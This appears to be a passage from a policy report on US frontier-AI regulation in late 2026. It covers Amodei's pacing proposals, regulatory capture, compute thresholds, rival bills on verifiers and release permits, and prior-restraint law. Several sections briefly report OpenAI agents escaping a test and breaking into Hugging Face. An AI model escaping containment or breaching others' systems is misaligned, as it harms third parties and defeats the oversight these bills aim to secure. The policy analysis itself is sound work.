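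If Congress imposed the waiting period, the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. They could lobby for the law together, which antitrust law generally allows. The November plan therefore avoids most of the antitrust problem, but it gives companies more to gain from capturing the regulator. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines' routes and fares. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

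Amodei prefers the comparison with the FAA, which decides whether an aircraft is safe. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the market needed another airline, and existing airlines had good reason to argue that it didn't. Testing whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons resembles the FAA's work. A general power to decide how fast AI should improve could become more like the board's, unless every delay depends on a specific safeguard that the company can put in place.

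### Who gains if the leaders slow down

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that a large laboratory can absorb fixed costs, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that businesses building many small, custom models can't. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that in August he had compared federal testing of models to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues.

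The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by the consultant Eric Miller, makes a similar case against the June proposals. Miller compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for cheap copies of its own products. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex rules. He doesn't estimate what a test would cost, and few ten-person start-ups train frontier models. His stronger point is about open models, which many start-ups build on. If the government blocked them, those start-ups might have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic.

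Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". If so, they should help challengers, who can catch up while the leaders wait. But this depends on which models the rules cover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October counted every model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model. Sacks points out that today's leading models use about 100 times more computation than that, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California's and New York's laws start at 10^26 FLOP.

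Suppose that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs $20 million and training one with 10^27 FLOP costs 100 times as much, or $2 billion. If each developer trains one model a year and spends $5 million on compliance, the rule adds 25% to the smaller developer's training bill and 0.25% to the larger one's. Sacks is right that such a threshold would burden firms well behind the frontier. Congress could raise the threshold or exempt companies that spend little on AI research, but the rule would then miss some dangerous smaller models, as the state laws do.

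A high threshold would still leave open which frontier companies have to wait. Suppose laboratory A is 90 days ahead of laboratory B and 270 days ahead of a Chinese rival, and the waiting period is 75 days.

| Who has to wait | A's lead after one round |
|---|---|
| A and B | Still 90 days over B |
| A only | 15 days over B |
| A and B, but not the Chinese rival | Still 90 days over B, and 195 days over the Chinese rival |

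These figures exaggerate the effect, because A could keep working with its older models while it waited. But they show that Amodei's reply holds only for challengers the rule exempts. If every company at the frontier must wait, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was then winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

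The plan's other weakness, shown in the bottom row, is that Chinese companies could gain 75 days in each round. If they were nine months behind, they would catch up in the fourth round. If they were about three months behind, which was the best closed model's lead over the best Chinese open one in early December, they would need only two. Amodei would tighten controls on chip exports to slow them down. He also wants international coordination, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline doesn't limit anyone's training.

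### Who writes the test

A company can gain more from an easy or peculiar test than from the rule that requires it. For example, if the test examines how a developer filters requests to its own servers, a company that publishes its weights will fail even if its model is harmless. Amodei suggests that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, might set the requirements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American securities firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that also encourages competition.

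Some of the few outsiders qualified to do the testing have links to Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR, which now evaluates Anthropic's models, has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of the foundation's co-founders works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also says that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

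These links don't prove bias. METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic, including that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so even an honest evaluator may be unable to tell the public what it found. The government could reduce both problems by choosing and paying the evaluators and deciding what the company may redact.

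That would give officials more power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is a little unfair, since Amodei asked for protections against favouritism in June and for a defined administrative process in November. But between the two, he proposed extending the power to block a model's release to cover its training and internal use. An official could then stop a product that no customer had seen, and few outsiders would know enough to object.

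### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down isn't enough. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive federal rules. If Congress never agreed on those rules, the pause could last indefinitely.

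A summary of the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The definition also covers systems that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the American government. The first part works only if the law specifies the tasks and the level of human performance. AI already exceeds almost everyone at mathematics, so a broad reading might ban products that millions of people use. If the definition covered only systems that match people at every task, a dangerous system that was bad at some ordinary task would be legal. The second part is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government.

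Enforcement would also have to begin before anyone had built such a system, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The government would therefore need to limit training computation, as a rough substitute for the definition, along with the monitored data centres and international inspections that Barnett describes. Without similar limits abroad, the ban would mostly move development to other countries.

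Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that Amodei's approach has a measurement problem too. They say scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so a regulator who judges models one at a time could give dangerous ones a "stamp of approval". This is a good reason to distrust a passing result, but less clearly a reason to prefer the Sanders and Casar bill, whose definition is even harder to test. A ceiling on computation would at least be easy to measure.

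OpenAI has proposed a middle option. In a memo published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Unlike the ban, this would eventually allow superintelligence. The proposal would need the same measurements, and it would raise the antitrust problem again if the companies agreed the limits among themselves.

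### Warning about the race while running in it

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including some who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

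METR's findings support the factual part of this charge. It estimated that perhaps 80% of the recent increase in Anthropic's speed came from AI doing AI research, the process Amodei wants to restrain. He concedes that staying ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can set an example, because recruits and customers then press its rivals to copy its safety practices. Rivals may well copy practices that are easy to adopt, but they are less likely to copy a long delay, because any company that doesn't delay gains an advantage.

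Anthropic's finances also make delay difficult. It raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. With such bills, Anthropic has little to gain from holding back its best products, which counts against the theory that it wants a slowdown for profit. But the same bills will tempt it to shorten any voluntary delay.

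Anthropic's lobbying is a better guide to what it wants than Amodei's essays are, though hypocrisy would not make his proposals wrong. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. By his account, it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and the government to be able to act before a danger is imminent.

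If this is the draft Sacks attacked, it combined a low threshold with a weak power to block models. It would have required small developers to comply but posed little threat to the largest. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

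## The bills of 2026: licensed auditors, release permits and government evaluators

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills that would let the federal government stop a dangerous frontier model, though none had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ mainly in who tests a model and whether it needs approval before release.

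Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
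| Approval before release | Not required | Required | The model must pass government tests first |
| Who can stop a release | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The government, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary |

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill would have overridden state laws on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. The revision would override only weaker ones, according to Trahan's 19 November summary, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI helps to build new AI. The revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

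### Three tiers of developer

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Larger companies have more duties. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. These figures include affiliated companies.

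A start-up that became a market leader would pass through all three tiers. The amounts in this example are invented.

| Stage | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier | New duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frontier model | $20 million | $600 million | Frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Successful product | $900 million | $4 billion | Large | Register, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an auditor every year |
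| Market leader | $8 billion | $15 billion | Very large | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety plan is good enough |

In the first tier, the start-up must publish its assessment of each model's catastrophic risks by the day of release and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One of these is simply "loss of control" of a frontier model. It would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which California's narrower definition did not cover.

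Once the start-up becomes large, it normally has 90 days to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. In the plan, the company must explain how it identifies dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these plans, whereas California lets companies choose their own standards. The auditor checks each year whether the company has followed its plan. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add at most 1.5% to the development budget of a company that spends $1 billion over three years.

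The tiers have the same gap as California's law. A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory with almost no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent on training. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so closing the gap would take another act of Congress. This restriction protects small firms from officials who want to regulate more of them, but it also prevents officials from adding a dangerous model that took less computation to train.

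### What the verifier judges

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its safety plan. Only very large developers need a verifier, which judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. That is much harder to judge, and the audits under the Illinois law don't cover it.

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods to the under secretary. The developer then hires the verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any weaknesses, and the verifier has another seven to say whether those fixes are adequate. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

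The verifier can't block a release. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to follow its recommendations either, though the under secretary's rules might.

Under the standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%, and the developer, which wants to pass, will supply much of the evidence on benefits.

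The test also does little about the basic externality, because customers and shareholders may receive most of the $20 billion while outsiders suffer most of the damage. A very profitable model could therefore pass at a level of risk to the public that would make a less useful one fail.

Verification would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier with room for a client got its licence in October 2027, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to hire a verifier. The first regular report might not arrive until April 2029.

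### Stopping a model in an emergency

The emergency power has no such delay. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's law. The harm must come from a single incident involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model that escapes control.

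| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | Takes effect on delivery and expires after 45 days at most |
| Company's request for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| Decision after the hearing | Within 30 days of the request |
| Final order | Expires after 90 days, unless the secretary renews it on a new finding |

The secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first. The order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and the secretary has to show at the hearing that the evidence supports it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when a letter took its models offline "until further notice".

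The appeal offers companies limited protection. The official who runs the hearing may work for the secretary who signed the order. Except for certain constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge heard the case. That is about half the time by which the best closed models lead open ones. A federal court in Washington would then have to set a schedule within ten days, but it would have no deadline for a ruling and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

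The word "imminent" also limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material chance of a catastrophe. A secretary could argue that such a risk is present as soon as a model exists, even if the catastrophe is years away. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated time.

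Another clause bars every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. It seems designed to prevent a repeat of the June order, but it might not have blocked the order itself. The Commerce Department justified that order by citing the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, so a court would have had to decide whether an imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

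### The argument for competing verifiers

The non-profit Fathom campaigns for a competitive market of independent verification organisations. It argues that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to keep them in check. Its Washington Examiner article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, adds that outsiders rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because capabilities and good practice keep changing.

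Europe's rules for high-risk AI were delayed by more than a year, partly because the technical standards were late. A private verifier could revise a test in weeks, and could win business from its rivals by inventing a better one.

But competition improves the tests only if customers want better ones. The customers are AI companies, and some may want an easy test. Suppose there are six very large developers and three verifiers with two clients each. A verifier that upsets one client could lose half its income. The Boeing engineers who checked aircraft for the government faced similar pressure from their employer.

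### Verifiers paid by the companies they judge

The July bill has several protections against lenient verifiers. Verifiers must disclose their funding and follow rules on conflicts of interest. The under secretary can order a second assessment to check the first, and must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

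Losing its licence would cost a verifier much more than losing one client, so the threat of revocation could work well. It could also encourage defensive reports. A verifier that recommends 200 changes can more easily say later that it included the one that mattered, but the developer may not know which to make first.

The other protections are less complete. The bill bars a large developer from tying its annual auditor's pay to the audit's result, but it leaves the verifier's pay to later rules. The developer would also choose its own verifier, as it chooses its auditor under the Illinois law.

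Licensed verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this immunity is so broad that a merely careless verifier would risk almost nothing except its licence.

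### Too few qualified people

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry is sensible, but it further shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

The July bill lets verifiers hire specialist subcontractors, which would help a general auditing firm that lacks, for example, a biologist. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, to study the market every year, including the number of verifiers, their capacity, their independence and the obstacles to new ones. Because the first study is due within a year of the bill becoming law, Congress could learn of a shortage before developers had to hire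 verifiers.

A study doesn't train any evaluators, though. A June draft of the legislation would have given CAISI $100 million a year for work that included overseeing the verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The only such funding in the July bill is registration fees. A LessWrong essay makes a similar complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. An office with few experts would have trouble telling a good verifier from a bad one, and might simply license the best-known firms.

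### When a shortage acts as a ban

Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares verifiers to bridge inspectors. If only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, the queue can stop construction as effectively as a ban. The newsletter acknowledges that the bill's sponsors anticipated this problem, but calls for stronger guarantees that new laboratories can get through the process before their money runs out.

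Under the July FRONTIER Act, a queue for verifiers would not directly stop a release, because no model needs a verifier's approval. But a very large developer that failed to hire a verifier could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but about 22% for one that has just crossed the threshold with $5 billion over three years. The duty to hire a verifier begins only after the under secretary has licensed at least one with capacity. But the bill doesn't exempt a developer that can't find a verifier later because that one is full or has lost its licence.

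The queue would matter far more under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release and also relies on independent verification organisations. Suppose three of these organisations can each finish four reviews a year, while six developers each want to release four models a year. The organisations would review 12 of the 24 models, and the other 12 would stay off the market that year even though the government had refused none of them. The backlog would also give verifiers a reason to serve large, regular clients first.

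### The White House Accord and its deadline

Without waiting for Congress, the government has asked companies to hire auditors. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that in early December a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

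The deadline could bring some scrutiny at least a year before the July FRONTIER Act would. The first audits would also show how long the work takes, what it costs and how much access companies allow. But a company can meet the deadline just by signing a contract. No agency has licensed the auditors, and no law requires the companies to give them full access or act on what they find.

With about four weeks to hire someone, companies may choose a familiar firm over the most demanding one. Few people are qualified for this work, and these contracts could occupy many of them. A firm that comes to depend on such contracts might later struggle to prove it is independent enough for a federal licence.

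Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Schiff replied that high profits and competition make voluntary limits hard to sustain. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports his argument. But companies that remember how officials treated Anthropic in June may be reluctant to ignore a White House request, whatever its legal status.

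### Release permits and government evaluators

Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace that kind of pressure with a legal requirement. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect make the Trump administration's informal approvals official. A law could improve on those approvals by adding the public threshold and deadline that De Mooy recommends.

Federal law already lets companies challenge an agency's final decision, or an unreasonable delay, in court. This right would apply to permits unless Congress changed it. But such cases can easily take months, which is too long for a developer waiting to release a frontier model.

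Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff rather than private verifiers would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

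Government evaluators don't depend on developers for their income, which removes the clearest conflict of interest in private verification, but they could still be captured in other ways. Officials could also use what they learned about unreleased products to punish one company or help another.

The shortage of experts would also remain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal under which CAISI would test every frontier model, but developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute warns that such a rule is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If models had to wait for a late test, as they might under the SAFE AI Act, the shortage would delay products instead of weakening safety.

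The draft's liability rule is a bigger departure from the July FRONTIER Act. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face could have claimed its repair costs from OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would fine companies that break its rules, but it leaves victims to rely on existing law for compensation. Liability would shift more of the cost of harm to third parties onto the developer, up to the limit of what it could pay.

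In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors promise due process and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers. Those powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the draft's other rules would take effect after 18 months. Officials need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but 18 months is about six times as long as the best closed models' lead over open ones, so the first standards might describe models that are no longer at the frontier.

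### A narrower bill for shutting systems down

The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Companies would have to stay able to shut down their most powerful systems and report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reports.

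The bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. It also covers only systems that companies offer to others, whereas the agents used an unreleased model. Finally, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If each new model counted as a separate system, every model would be exempt when it first went on sale, before anyone had much experience of its dangers.

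### Whether a model is speech

Any law that requires approval before release may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that blocks expression before it happens. A newspaper that publishes a libel may have to pay damages, but the government can rarely stop it from publishing. Punishment after publication at least lets the public see what the dispute is about.

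The first difficulty is deciding whether a model's weights are speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court had ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that export licences for encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint, but it withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, which never took place because the government relaxed its rules.

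Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. Researchers publish them to share their work, but nobody can get an idea from reading billions of numbers the way a programmer can from reading a few lines of code. Training software produces the individual numbers, and people use them mainly to make a computer do something. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to rule that they were. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights or chatbot answers are speech.

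Even if weights are speech, Congress could regulate some of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support a rule against releasing models that can design a pandemic germ, but not a rule against models that criticise the president. Limits on training or internal use should be easier to defend than limits on publication, because they mostly restrict what a company does inside its own laboratory.

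The government might also defend a restriction by pointing to the danger. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after other people had published similar information. A ban on one model would have the same weakness if an equally capable open model was already available.

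### Safeguards for approval before release

The Supreme Court set out procedures for prior approval in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, the ruling must come promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected speech. In other cases the Supreme Court has required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the message.

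If these rules applied to AI models, the July FRONTIER Act would meet only some of them. Its emergency orders expire, and the commerce secretary has to justify them at the hearing. But the company, rather than the government, has to go to court, and it normally can't do that until the secretary issues a final order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but this may not help a company that argues only that officials used the power to suppress speech in a particular case.

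A permit system such as the MONITOR Act's would face a harder test, because it would hold back every covered model, not just those officials had reason to fear. Deadlines, written reasons and a published threshold would make the system easier to defend. Keeping the approvals informal would not avoid the problem, since the Supreme Court has held, most recently in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), that officials can't use threats against private companies to suppress speech.

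Anthropic's draft bill is the closest to the film case in its procedure. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Much of that difficulty comes from the draft's requirement that a catastrophe be imminent, rather than from the need to ask a judge.

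Judges can act quickly. On 15 June 1971 the Nixon administration asked a judge to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The judge temporarily blocked publication that day, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on 30 June. The case took 15 days, a third of the time a provisional order could last under the July FRONTIER Act. Evidence about an AI model may take longer to examine, but a judge could pause a release for a few days while both sides prepared their evidence.
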